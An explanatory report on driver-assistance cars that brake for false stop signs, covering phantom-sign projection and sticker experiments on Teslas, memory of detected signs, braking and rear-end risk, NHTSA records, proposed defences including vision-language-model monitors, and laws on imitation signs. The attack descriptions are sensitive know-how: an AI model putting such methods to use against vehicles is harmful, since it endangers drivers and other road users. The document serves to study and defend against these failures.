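A weak reflection doesn't prove that a sign is fake, and a car that ignored every dull sign could miss real ones. Zhang and colleagues used lidar to estimate how well 462 traffic signs in Columbia, Missouri, reflected light, and flagged 68 of them (15%) for immediate replacement because they reflected too little. The strength of the reflection also changes with distance and viewing angle, so the software has to correct for both before comparing a sign with any fixed limit.

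## How does a wrong reading become braking, and how dangerous is it?

A Tesla can register a stop sign that is visible for less than half a second, according to experiments at Ben-Gurion University. The danger depends on whether the software keeps that detection, how hard the car brakes and how close the vehicle behind is.

### How briefly a sign can appear

The Ben-Gurion team projected videos of stop signs onto a white screen 2 m in front of a Tesla Model X. The videos ran at 24 frames per second. In the first, the sign appeared for one frame each second, or about 41 milliseconds. Each later video showed it for one frame longer, until it filled the whole second. The car detected every sign shown for more than 416 milliseconds.

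The videos with these longer displays showed the sign about 100 times, but these weren't separate trials. When the sign stayed up for 20 frames, the screen went blank for only about a fifth of a second before the next showing, so the software may have carried a detection over. The sign was also far closer than a car would normally first see one, and a small, distant sign may need to be shown for longer.

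Even so, a car has plenty of time to detect a roadside picture. At 35 mph it covers 6.5 m in 416 milliseconds, while a sign readable from 50 m away stays in view for more than three seconds.

*Demo*, a short 2021 paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes a test in which they inserted a stop sign into 500 milliseconds of a McDonald's commercial and played the commercial on a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed campus road. A Model X on Autopilot identified the sign and stopped.

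A television of that size is about 21 inches tall, and the stop sign took up one corner of the picture, so the sign was much smaller than a standard 30-inch one. The screen also stood in the car's path, where no real billboard would be. The team does not describe a run with the unaltered commercial, which would have shown whether the car stopped for the television itself. The sign is the more likely cause because Autopilot had identified it, but this was a single demonstration.

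Nassi and colleagues argue that the car trusted its camera over its depth sensors. Their television test is weak evidence for this because the television was a solid object the sensors could have detected. Projecting a pedestrian onto a closed road was a better test because nothing upright was there. A Model X slowed from 18 mph to 14 mph in response. These results show how fast such a system can react, but not how a current Tesla would behave.

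### What the car remembers

A half-second detection matters more if the car stores it. Wang and colleagues tested this spatial memorization in four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. With each car stationary, they showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the place where the sign had been and watched the car's display. They repeated each combination three times.

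Two of the four cars could read stop signs. One still remembered the sign after a minute and cleared it only after passing the spot, while the other had forgotten it in all 18 trials. All three cars that could read speed limits remembered them. Spatial memorization therefore seems common for speed limits, but the two cars that read stop signs gave opposite results. Wang and colleagues didn't name the models. They observed only the display, so their test doesn't show whether a car would brake for a remembered sign.

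Memory is useful when a van or a branch hides a real sign for a moment. But it also gives a false sign many chances to register. Suppose a detector mistakes a restaurant logo for a stop sign in 5% of camera frames, and the car remembers any sign it detects even once. If *p* is the chance of an error in one frame and *n* is the number of frames, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

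With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 20 frames, about one second of video at a common camera rate, the chance of at least one false detection is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A detector that reads the logo correctly in 95% of frames would still report a false stop sign at least once in most passes.

By the same arithmetic, a system that remembers earlier detections is unlikely to miss a real sign. If the detector recognises a badly faded stop sign in only 20% of frames, the chance that it misses the sign in 20 frames in a row is 0.8^20, or about 1%. Engineers who worry more about missed signs than needless stops have a good reason to build in this memory.

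Wang and colleagues apply this reasoning to stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to store a sign in memory. If an attacker has a 50% chance of fooling the detector in each of five stretches, the car registers a fake sign 97% of the time but misses a real one only 3% of the time. They prove that when the chances per stretch are equal, faking a sign is never harder than hiding a real one.

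Memory can't help when the car never detects the sign. In road tests, Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker designed to hide a sign, and two worked. Both hid a stop sign from the car that remembered stop signs.

The 64% is probably too high, because frames are not independent. Two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show nearly the same logo in the same light, so a detector that misreads one will probably misread the next. If every frame always gave the same result, the chance of a false sign would be 5%, regardless of the number of frames. The true figure would normally fall between 5% and 64%. The error rate also changes during the approach, as the logo grows and its details become clearer.

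Software may also require several detections in a row before it accepts a sign. If errors were independent from frame to frame, requiring three in a row would cut the 64% to about 0.2%. Like tracking, this helps only with errors that come and go between frames, not with a realistic picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

### How hard the car brakes

Once the software accepts a sign, it has to choose a stopping point and stop within the remaining distance. The constant deceleration needed is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance. The table gives it in metres per second squared (m/s²). For comparison, gravity is 9.8 m/s².

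| Distance left when the car reacts | Braking needed at 35 mph | Braking needed at 45 mph (20 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1.2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 2.4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 4.9 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

At 45 mph, a car that reacts 100 m from the sign slows gently, and its passengers may hardly notice. If it reacts at 25 m, it needs nearly all the grip that tyres have on a dry road to stop in time, so late detections are more dangerous.

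A printed billboard is usually in view for a long time, so the car can react early. A digital billboard can change when the car is close, and a parked truck can suddenly come into view around a bend. A car that mistakes a large, distant picture for a normal sign nearby will brake harder than the real distance requires.

### The car behind

A needless stop on an empty road costs a few seconds. With traffic behind, the main danger is a rear-end collision.

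Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), one behind the other, and the front car brakes to a stop for a picture of a stop sign. Both cars brake equally hard, so they need the same distance to stop once they start braking. But the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and travels 20 × 1.5 = 30 m at full speed in that time. The gap between the cars must be at least 30 m, or they will collide.

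This minimum doesn't depend on how hard the cars brake, as long as they brake equally, but the severity of a collision does. If the gap is 20 m and both cars brake at 4 m/s², the rear car hits the front one about four seconds after the front car starts braking, moving 6 m/s (13 mph) faster. At 2 m/s², the difference would be 3 m/s.

Assuming equal braking can understate the gap needed. A loaded truck that can brake at only 3 m/s² behind a car braking at 4 m/s² needs about 47 m. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs 50 m even if both vehicles brake equally hard. Reactions may well be slower than usual here, since the driver behind sees no junction, queue or obstacle that would explain the stop.

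The gap to the car behind shrinks much less when a car only slows down than when it stops. If the driver behind brakes the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 1.5 seconds times the speed lost. Losing 10 to 20 mph shortens it by 7 to 13 m, compared with 30 m for a full stop from 45 mph. This difference matters when interpreting the official record, which consists mostly of partial slowdowns.

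### The official record on unexpected braking

The largest inquiry into cars that slow down with driver assistance switched on is NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA (2022) opened it after receiving 354 complaints over nine months. The total had risen to 758 by early May, according to the agency's letter to Tesla, and eventually reached 1,182, so nearly two-thirds of the complaints had reached the agency within three months of the opening.

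Tesla's own files added far more reports. NHTSA (2026) counted 25,900 after removing duplicates, and a separate entry lists 3,547 individual cars. If those cars account for all the reports, about one car in 200 was involved, and each car involved produced seven reports on average.

NHTSA found no crash, injury or death in any of them. It closed the inquiry because the cars had stayed in their lanes and the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the steep fall in incidents was another reason. NHTSA did not rule out a safety defect, and it reserved the right to act later.

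The 25,900 reports include no crashes, which suggests that fewer than about one such slowdown in 8,600 ends in a crash, if the reports are typical and owners and Tesla would have mentioned any crash. That is reassuring about losing 10 to 20 mph on a highway, but much less so about a complete stop, which uses up several times as much of the gap to the car behind.

Honda's cars have a worse crash record, but NHTSA's inquiries into them concern automatic emergency braking, which is meant to avoid collisions and normally doesn't respond to road signs.

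| Cars | Reports | Crashes | Last step on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 | 47 | Upgraded in April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | Upgraded after a first inquiry in 2024 |

The CR-V and Accord inquiry began with 278 complaints and six crashes, in an estimated 1.7 million cars, according to NHTSA (2022). When the agency moved it to a more detailed stage, called an engineering analysis, it had the 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that "may relate to the alleged defect" (NHTSA, 2024). For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA recorded eight people hurt. These figures show that needless braking can injure people, but not how often it does, because drivers are more likely to report an event that ended in a crash.

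An Australian class action on behalf of 10,000 Tesla drivers accuses the company of misleading buyers about unexpected "phantom" braking, battery range and self-driving. Tesla says it does not mischaracterise its product. The Star's *Australian judge criticises Tesla for 'gobsmacking' slow progress in class action lawsuit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Federal Court judge warned Tesla to expect "a really bad time" if it did not cooperate, after hearing that it had produced only 2,000 documents in eight months. Levine's *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025, revised August 2026) lists a further hearing on 1 September and no settlement. The court has not yet decided whether the braking was a defect or what caused it.

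None of these records links a crash to a false stop sign. The Li Auto crash in Hubei comes closest, but that car braked for a picture of a vehicle. The Tesla owner at the freeway exit described a near miss, having cancelled an early stop to avoid being hit from behind, but the sign there was real.

### How often do cars stop for false signs?

Nobody appears to have published a rate for how often a misread sign leads to braking. NHTSA (2024) listed the stop-sign function among the systems covered by its Tesla inquiry, along with cruise control, Autosteer, Full Self-Driving and, where relevant, emergency braking. Any of the reports it counted could therefore have been caused by a shadow, a bridge, a truck in the next lane or a sign. NHTSA also noted that some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which suggests that signs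 were not the main cause.

Two owner complaints republished by VehicleFlaws give a little more detail, though nobody has verified either. In *NHTSA Complaint #11479245*, a Model 3 owner says the car repeatedly slowed on the I-8 and I-10 between San Diego and Tucson. Interstate highways have no stop signs on their main lanes, so this is almost certainly a different fault. *NHTSA Complaint #11604996* describes recurring trouble at two particular intersections, which suggests a fixed trigger, perhaps a sign, a traffic light or a wrong map entry. Tesla checked that car remotely, found nothing wrong and replied that it may occasionally brake "when not required".

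Tesla may already have the data to separate the causes of false braking. In July 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for details of every reported incident, including the speed before and after, whether there was video and what target the car had detected. The agency also asked for the braking force and duration in 148 video clips that an earlier internal investigation had classed as false-positive slowdowns. A count of the incidents in which the target was a stop sign would be the first official figure on the subject.

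Calculating a rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven with the function on. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in a different inquiry, into Teslas that break traffic laws while using Full Self-Driving. It opened that inquiry in October 2025 for about 2.9 million cars (NHTSA, 2025), and the inquiry was still open the following March, according to Electrek. NHTSA also asked how the car had classified the signs and signals in each incident, and whether that conflicted with its map.

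But this inquiry concerns cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. A Tesla that stops for a poster breaks no rule on the agency's list, so even a complete answer from the company would not cover needless stops.

Outside pressure for better figures has focused on crashes. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla's safety claims for Full Self-Driving rested on weak analysis and exposed "dangerous gaps" in the agency's own data. A needless stop that harms no one is even harder to count, since the only record may be in the car's memory.

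### What the driver can do about it

In driver assistance, the driver is the last safeguard against a false stop. Drivers who complained to NHTSA typically pressed the accelerator to end the slowdown, which may help explain why their cars lost only 10 to 20 mph. A car braking at 4 m/s² loses 13 mph in the 1.5 seconds that a driver might need to react. Some of the recorded slowdowns could have become complete stops if nobody had intervened, so the recorded speed losses partly depend on how alert the drivers were.

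A stop for a sign is harder to cancel because a quick tap on the accelerator is not enough, and the driver must first work out that the sign is false. A driver who knows the road can do this quickly, but a visitor who sees an alert that the car is stopping may look for the sign, fail to find it and assume that the car detected something they missed.

Asking the driver to confirm each stop would prevent some of these errors, but there is rarely time. At 35 mph, a car braking at 3 m/s² needs 41 m to stop. If it detects the sign at 100 m, the driver has 3.8 seconds to answer before braking must begin. At 50 m, the driver has 0.6 seconds. The car also needs a default action for when the driver doesn't answer. If the default is to drive on, the car will run real stop signs when the driver is inattentive, and if the default is to stop, it will still stop for false ones.

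Tesla's early software stopped by default, even at green lights, which guarded against running a red one at the price of more needless stops.

A car can tell the driver clearly what it is about to do, and why, without giving up any braking distance. In its inquiry into traffic violations, NHTSA (2025) is examining whether Tesla's warnings are accurate, conspicuous and early enough for a driver to supervise the car and intervene. It asked Tesla how much time passed between the first alert and each violation. Measuring the same interval for false stops would show whether drivers have a realistic chance to prevent them.

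Repeated errors also change how people drive. After a few slowdowns, the driver on the way to Tucson stayed ready to press the accelerator. This is a sensible precaution on an interstate, but it could be dangerous on a street with junctions, where the driver may also override the car's response to a real sign. If nine of a car's ten surprising stops are false, a driver who always presses the accelerator will be right nine times, but the tenth time will drive through a stop sign that the car had detected and the driver had missed.

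## What would make a car ignore a sign that is not a control?

A driver can override a false stop only after noticing it, so the better remedy is software that rejects the sign before the car brakes. Researchers have tried software that judges a sign by its appearance, its surroundings, its place on a map or the meaning of the whole scene. They tested these methods on projections, recorded drives, simulations and generated video. Nobody appears to have published a count of a production car's needless stops before and after any such fix.

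### Checking each sign a second time

The Ben-Gurion researchers who made a Tesla stop for a sign in a television commercial also built a defence called GhostBusters. It classifies each sign the car's detector finds as real or a "phantom", the team's word for a projected or displayed object, and requires no change to the detector.

Four small neural networks each process one kind of evidence. The surface network receives the sign's face in full colour and checks it for textures that no sign has, such as bricks or leaves showing through. The light network receives only the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign gives off more light than a real one. The depth network receives a map of how far each part of the image moved between frames, which roughly indicates distance because near things shift more than far ones as the car drives. The context network receives the area around the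 sign, with the sign blanked out.

A fifth network combines the four results into a final classification. The team split the work because a single network would rely mostly on brightness, the easiest clue, and could fail on a new surface.

To train the context network, the team used 20,658 patches cut from ordinary road images, some with a sign in the centre and some without. They blanked out the centre of every patch, so the network could learn only from the surroundings, such as a post below the blank, a kerb or open sky. Patches that had contained a sign counted as good context, and the rest as bad context, where a sign would be wrong. The other three networks learned from dashcam images of real signs on city streets at night and of signs projected onto nine different surfaces.

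On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters had a true positive rate of 0.994 and a false positive rate of zero. The team does not define a positive outright, but it wants false positives to be rare because a car detects millions of objects, so a false positive is most likely a real sign rejected as a phantom, and so missed. On that reading, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real sign. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. GhostBusters takes about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, which is fast enough for a moving car.

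The team set the threshold to produce the zero, so it is weak evidence that the system never rejects a real sign. If half the test images showed real signs, the system could still reject as many as about one in 850. At that rate, a driver who passes 20 stop signs a day would encounter the error about every six weeks. The test images also came from the same recordings as the training images, which probably made them easier to classify than images from a new road.

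GhostBusters was not tested on printed billboards, vehicles or shirts, where it would lose most of its evidence. By day, a printed sign is smooth and reflects light much as a real one does. Depth is also a weak clue, because a real stop sign is as flat as a picture of one. The verdict would then depend mostly on context. The context network might reject a stop sign with a giant police officer next to it, but its examples of bad context were random pieces of road, few of which would have included a billboard.

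Context would not help much with the Burger King case, because a restaurant logo on a roadside pole has nearly the same surroundings as a real sign. A truck door or a person's chest resembles neither group of patches, so the network could classify a sign there as a control or not. The same is true of a school bus's stop arm.

The team recommends retraining on the missing cases, which the blanked-out patches make fairly easy. Engineers could add billboards, truck doors and shirts to the bad contexts. They would also have to add school-bus arms and flaggers to the good contexts, or the network would learn that every stop sign on a vehicle or a person is false.

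### Signs that are part of something larger

The Qualcomm research system checks more directly what a sign belongs to. Lazar and colleagues label a sign as embedded in a larger one if its box in the image lies entirely inside the larger sign's box, the two signs' centres are close together in three dimensions, and both signs face nearly the same way. The distance condition separates a sign fixed to a panel from one that only stands in front of it. The method identifies embedded signs with 99% precision and recall.

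A stop sign printed on a billboard would probably meet all three conditions, but only if the detector also drew a box around the billboard. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) presents night-time images that could help, because they include a class for billboards and other large advertisement boards, a class earlier datasets lacked. A detector trained on these images should learn to find the billboard as well as the sign on it.

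The distance condition might need changing for billboards, though. The original check deals with cases such as a speed limit sign inside an information board, where the two centres are close. On a billboard 14 m wide, a stop sign in one corner could be 6 m from the centre of the panel. Lazar and colleagues use an adaptive threshold, but they don't report testing it on panels of this kind.

A sign embedded in a larger panel may be binding. A speed limit inside an information board, for example, can apply to every car on the road, so the software has to identify the type of panel before it ignores the sign. It could reasonably ignore a stop sign inside an advertisement, but not every embedded sign.

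Engineers could extend the check to trucks and people, which cars already detect, by treating the vehicle or the wearer as the larger object. This would catch a picture on a truck door or a print on a shirt. But an oncoming driver sees a school bus's extended stop arm in front of the side of the bus, so the sign's box can lie entirely inside the bus's box. The same can happen when a road worker holds a stop paddle against their chest. The software would need exceptions for school buses and for road workers directing traffic.

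### Lanes, maps and other drivers

A car can also check whether a sign stands where it could apply. The Qualcomm system treats a sign as relevant only if it is within 5 m of a lane and inside an area drawn around the lanes. This rule was right for 76% of signs.

The rule could reject billboards set well back from the road, perhaps including the one that stopped Weedman's Tesla. But it would need an accurate distance to the sign, which a single camera may not supply. It would also usually accept signs close to the lane, whether on posters, trucks or people.

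It also makes too many errors to decide alone whether a car should brake. It accepted a third of the irrelevant signs and rejected 11% of the relevant ones, so a car that braked only for the signs it accepted might run 11 of every 100 real stop signs.

A map that lists stop signs is a stronger check, but only where it is complete and current. *SignEye* instead treats sign reading as a way to update maps and to fill gaps when signs change temporarily.

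Records from other cars could help complete the map. Suppose one driver in five fails to slow down at a real stop sign. If drivers behave independently, the chance that ten in a row fail to slow is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Ten drivers in a row passing a billboard at full speed would therefore be strong evidence that no stop sign applies there.

This method suits billboards and restaurant logos, which stay in one place, but not trucks and T-shirts. It also needs recent records, because drivers would not have stopped for a real sign before it was put up. Tesla promised to learn from its fleet in this way but does not appear to have published any results for false stop signs.

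### Asking a language model about the scene

Since 2023, several teams have tried to give cars something closer to a driver's common sense by using language models trained on huge amounts of text. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) simulated a car that stopped for any stop sign its detector found. In 16 of their scenes, the sign was part of a billboard or poster. Twice a second, another detector turned the camera image into a list of objects with short descriptions, such as "on a billboard". A language model then checked the list for anything that might confuse the car.

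The model raised an alert for 15 of the 16 pictured signs, and for all 16 when the team replaced the detector's list with a correct one. A conventional method, which measures the detector's uncertainty, caught only two. The detector was confident and, in a sense, correct, because the billboard did show a stop sign.

Two years later, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, found far lower rates in the same kind of simulated scene. When given each image directly, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, flagged only 12% of those with a stop-sign billboard. The team's own best method, which compared each object in the image with a store of normal driving scenes, flagged 17% of the billboard images but also 11% of the normal ones. Billboards and stop signs both appear in normal scenes, so a system that looks for unfamiliar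 objects has little to detect.

The two studies also counted success differently. Elhafsi and colleagues counted a billboard as caught if the model raised an alert at any moment while the billboard was in view, whereas Ronecker and colleagues scored each image separately. If a model had a 12% chance of flagging each image, independently of the others, it would have a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 20 (1 − 0.88^20). The scoring could therefore explain much of the gap between 94% and 12%.

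The generous count would lead to mistakes when the scene is normal. In episodes with only ordinary stop signs, the model used by Elhafsi and colleagues raised false alerts in 9% of its checks. If a car took ten images of a real stop sign while approaching it, and ignored the sign after a single alert, it would ignore 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%, of real stop signs. Errors in neighbouring images tend to occur together, so the true figure would be lower, but still far too high for a road.

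GPT-4o could understand a scene and still misclassify it. In one example from Ronecker and colleagues, it classified the billboard as normal and explained that it "provides an important safety reminder about stopping", with no direct effect on the vehicle's operation. A driver would think the same. The prompt asked whether the scene contained anything that might make the car behave unsafely, and GPT-4o apparently did not consider that a car might obey the picture. It might have been better to ask whether a stop sign applied to the car. The version tested dates from November 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

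Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking that question in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*. They used a vision-language model, which takes images or video as input and produces text. The model first receives part of a clip, ending before the car's decisive action, and outputs whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. A second step compares that output with what the car did. Stopping for a sign on a billboard and driving over a fire hose at the scene of a fire both count as errors.

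The team tested this on 235 clips made by a video generator, including scenes with a stop sign in an advertisement, a stop sign on a person's clothing, and traffic lights carried as cargo. The two-step method judged 83% of the clips correctly, compared with 74.5% when the same model was asked for a verdict in one step. In a closely related run, the two-step method identified 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard.

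In one published example, a car slows from about 45 mph to a standstill under a billboard with a stop sign painted on it. The model's answer was that the sign "commands no action", because nobody would mount a real stop sign over a free-flowing highway.

The test has several weaknesses. The team prompted the model to distinguish physical hazards from depictions, which gives away much of the answer, and chose the prompt's wording from more than 30 versions tried on the same clips. Half of the 42 errors in the related run came from one group of scenes with a mural, so the model does not handle every kind of picture well. Adejumo and colleagues do not give separate scores for billboards or clothing.

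The method is also far too slow to prevent needless braking. The median answer took 46.9 seconds on a powerful data-centre chip, and at 35 mph a car covers about 730 m in that time. For now it could find needless stops in recordings, and engineers could use those stops as training examples.

Smaller models may be quicker. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) compares how well 33 vision-language models recognise unusual road scenes. The best results came from asking in turn about the street, the fixed infrastructure, the movable objects and the surroundings, which caught 89.6% of the unusual scenes. After extra training, a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, caught 90.8% and had an overall accuracy of 93.8%.

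A monitor like this would still have to raise far fewer false alarms in normal scenes before it could run all the time. If it checked once a second and raised a false alarm in 3% of those scenes, there would be about 100 false alarms an hour. A car could avoid most of them by running the monitor only when its detector reports a stop sign.

General vision-language models have also been poor at reading traffic signs in detail. *SignReasoner* (2026) reports that the best model tested without special training described them with 68% accuracy. The signs in the test gave complex information such as directions, notices and lane rules, so this is weak evidence about stop signs, which are much simpler.

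### Models that drive from the camera image

An end-to-end model learns to turn sensor data directly into a path for the car, without passing a list of signs to separate driving software. It usually learns this by imitating recorded drives. In principle it could learn to ignore stop signs on billboards because human drivers do, without anyone labelling them.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested this kind of generalisation by running seven recent driving models in a simulator, on pairs of routes that differed in only one way. Some of the differences were distractions that a car should ignore, such as a crowd standing on the sidewalk or a picture placed out of the way. The pictures showed a running child and a red traffic light, but not a stop sign.

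The models performed better with distractions than with any other type of change, and most kept driving almost normally. This is the most encouraging evidence that end-to-end models might ignore billboards. But the team scored the distractions as one group, so a model could have scored well and still braked for the pictures.

The same models often failed to stop when they should have. When the team blocked the road with a wall, usually printed with a full-size photograph of a road, the four strongest models dropped from nearly perfect scores to zero, and several of them mistook the photograph for more road. The models also often failed to stop when trucks or hay bales blocked the way. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that the models tended to fall back on following the lane in any unfamiliar situation. A model that does this would drive past a billboard without understanding it, and might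 drive past an unfamiliar flagger for the same reason.

The models recognised real stop signs fairly reliably. When the team covered stop signs with snow, stickers and other textures, three of the four strongest models stopped as before. The fourth, SimLingo, which includes a vision-language model, broke the stop rule in 33% of scenarios instead of 6%, mainly because it stopped too far from the line. Its overall score also fell by 23% on the changed routes, compared with 15% and 16.5% for two strong models without a language component, so adding a language model evidently does not guarantee better judgement.

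These models also face a trade-off between false positives and missed signs. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) describes two changes to the training of an end-to-end model. One gave more weight to the rare moments when the human driver braked or set off, and the other taught the model the state of traffic lights and stop lines. Together they cut the share of red lights at which the car overshot the line from 7.3% to 6.8%, but the model also made more false stops at green lights. Training a model to miss fewer stop signs could have the same side effect.

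*LightEMMA* (2025), a comparison of vision-language models as drivers, shows both errors in one scene. At a red light with a stopped car ahead, some models recognised the situation but planned to brake much too hard, while others planned to drive straight through.

### What a stricter car would miss

The risk of ignoring more signs depends on how likely a real one is at that spot. Bayes' rule makes this precise using the odds that a sign is real, which are the chance that it is real divided by the chance that it is not. The odds after a detection equal the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence.

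Suppose a detector is 1,000 times as likely to report a stop sign when one applies to the car as when none does. The odds that one applies might be 1 to 100,000 in the middle of a block where the map shows no stop sign, and a detection would raise them to 1 to 100, or about 1%. At a junction missing from the map, the odds might start at 1 to 100, and the same detection would raise them to 10 to 1, or about 91%. A car that braked only when the probability was above 50% would stop at the junction and ignore the sign mid-block.

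That rule would reject a billboard in the middle of a block, but it would also reject a flagger at a burst water pipe and a stop sign that a road crew had put up that morning, because their starting odds are just as low. The car needs further evidence to tell the flagger and the new sign from the billboard. The table adjusts the odds again for the sign's surroundings, multiplying or dividing them by amounts chosen for illustration.

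| What the car meets | Chance after the detection | Further evidence | Chance after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard picture, mid-block | 1% | Advertising panel around the sign: odds divided by 100 | 0.01% |
| Flagger, mid-block | 1% | Paddle, vest and cones: odds multiplied by 1,000 | 91% |
| New stop sign, unmapped junction | 91% | Post beside the lane: odds multiplied by 10 | 99% |
| Billboard picture beside an unmapped junction | 91% | Advertising panel around the sign: odds divided by 100 | 9% |
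| Real sign in front of a billboard, unmapped junction | 91% | Apparent panel around the sign: odds divided by 100 | 9% |

The last two rows are identical, so a car that ignores the picture will also run the real sign. The arithmetic is also valid only if each piece of evidence is independent, but successive images of one billboard are not.

The 50% limit is too high for a safe car, because running a stop sign is usually much worse than stopping for nothing. If missing a sign is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real sign is above about 0.1%. At 1%, it would brake for the mid-block billboard despite the map. It would drive on only with the evidence of the panel, which lowers the chance to 0.01%. It would brake in both of the last two rows, so it would obey the real sign in front of the billboard but also stop for a picture like the one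 that fooled Weedman's Tesla. Maps alone therefore can't prevent many needless stops unless designers accept more missed signs.

### A real sign in front of a billboard

Jalopnik's writer feared that a car would ignore a real stop sign because of a billboard behind it, and a similar error has already happened in simulation. In tests by Elhafsi and colleagues, the detector that wrote the descriptions mistook a real stop sign for a picture on a billboard, although the scene contained no billboard. A car that ignored stop signs on billboards would have run the real one. The team suspected that the lighting had made the background look flat.

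Lidar could prevent many of these errors by showing that the sign stands several metres in front of the panel. Lazar and colleagues' embedded label uses distance in this way. A sign that meets the three conditions in a single frame keeps the label for as long as the system tracks it. This stops the label from flickering, but one bad measurement would be enough to make the system treat a real sign as part of the billboard until the car had passed it.

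With only a camera, the car has to compare how the sign and the billboard move in the image. For example, a real sign might stand 50 m ahead of the camera and 4 m to the side, with a billboard 5 m behind it. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, the sign shifts about 2 pixels against the billboard after the car drives 10 m, and nearly 8 pixels after 20 m. A sign printed on the billboard would not shift against it at all.

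At 35 mph, a car that decides 50 m from the sign instead of 100 m has 3.2 more seconds to collect this evidence but must then brake twice as hard. That is probably worthwhile if the car sees the sign early.

Jalopnik's writer suggested putting a QR code or something similar on real signs, so that cars could reject any sign without one. The first difficulty is that a car would have to be close to the sign to read the code. The smallest standard QR code is 21 squares wide, and a camera needs about two pixels for each square. Even if the code covered the whole width of a 30-inch sign, the camera in the example could not read it until the car was about 18 m away, and stopping from 35 mph in that distance would take very hard braking.

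A simpler code with larger squares would be readable from farther away, but it would also appear in a photograph of a real sign and on a real sign carried by a truck. Engineers could solve both problems by encoding the sign's location for the car to compare with its own. Portable signs would then need a new code whenever a crew moved them. Until road authorities replaced every older sign, a car that stopped only for signs with the code would run the ones without it.

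## Who may display a stop sign, and who answers for the mistake?

Many governments ban displays that imitate traffic signs. Lawmakers wrote most of these bans to protect human drivers, long before cars could detect signs. No court appears to have decided whether the bans cover a picture that only a car would mistake for a real sign, or who is liable when a car brakes for one.

### What the bans cover

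The US federal rules on highway advertising come from a 1958 programme in which states agreed to control advertising beside new Interstate highways. Under eCFR's *Highway Beautification*, a participating state may not permit an advertisement that "imitates or resembles any official traffic sign, signal or device", or one that appears to direct traffic. The ban covers only signs that are visible from the main lanes and within 660 feet of the highway's edge, whoever owns the land, and it leaves out many commercial and industrial zones. Interstates have no stop signs on their main lanes, so the ban applies mostly where a car already has good reason to disregard a stop sign.

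Other federal rules cover more highways but address different matters. eCFR's *Statutory requirements* lists the kinds of sign allowed beside Interstate and other major federally funded highways, such as official notices and signs advertising a business on its own premises. The standards for directional signs, which guide travellers to parks and historic sites, do not ban imitation.

State law covers far more roads. Many states base their traffic laws on the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model code whose rules of the road are only recommendations until a state enacts them, according to FHWA's manual. The Illinois General Assembly's *Display of Unauthorized Signs, Signals or Markings* forbids anyone to place or display "upon or in view of any highway" an unauthorised sign that imitates or resembles an official one. The words "in view of" extend the ban to private land. Illinois also forbids unauthorised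 signs that attempt to direct traffic, whatever they look like.

New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Display of unauthorized signs, signals, or markings* (2014), also covers signs "likely to be construed as" official. The state declares such signs a public nuisance, and the police may remove them without notice, according to FindLaw's *Display of unauthorized signs, signals, or markings*. California's ban, unchanged since 1967, also forbids "any unofficial sign" in view of a highway, according to Public.law's *Vehicle Code section 21465*. Read literally, this would outlaw every shop sign on a main street, so a court would have to look beyond the wording to find the limit.

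Outside the United States, many countries have joined the Vienna *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968). They promise to ban the installation of any board, notice, marking or device that "might be confused with signs or other traffic control devices", whether on public or private land. The treaty binds governments, so an advertiser breaks the law only if the country has passed its own ban.

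None of these texts specifies whether the confused party must be human. New York's "construed" and the Convention's "confused" fit a person best, and the Convention defines a driver as a person. "Resembles" is less clear, because a court could take a detector's error as evidence of resemblance. But a sign's legality would then depend on a carmaker's software. If Tesla fixed the Burger King error in 2021, as Business Insider reported, the restaurant's sign would have been illegal in 2020 and legal a year later. A court would probably avoid that result by asking whether a person would see the resemblance.

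### Billboards, logos, trucks and shirts

The table applies the wording to the four kinds of display. These are readings of the text, not rulings.

| Display | Federal Interstate ban | State ban like Illinois's | Vienna Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety billboard with a faithful stop sign | Probably applies beside a controlled Interstate, unless the billboard is an official notice | Unclear | Applies if a driver might be confused |
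| Restaurant logo | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Stop-sign picture on a truck | Does not apply, because it covers land beside the road | Probably applies | Unclear whether a sticker is "installed" |
| Stop-sign shirt | Does not apply | Applies on a literal reading | Probably does not apply |

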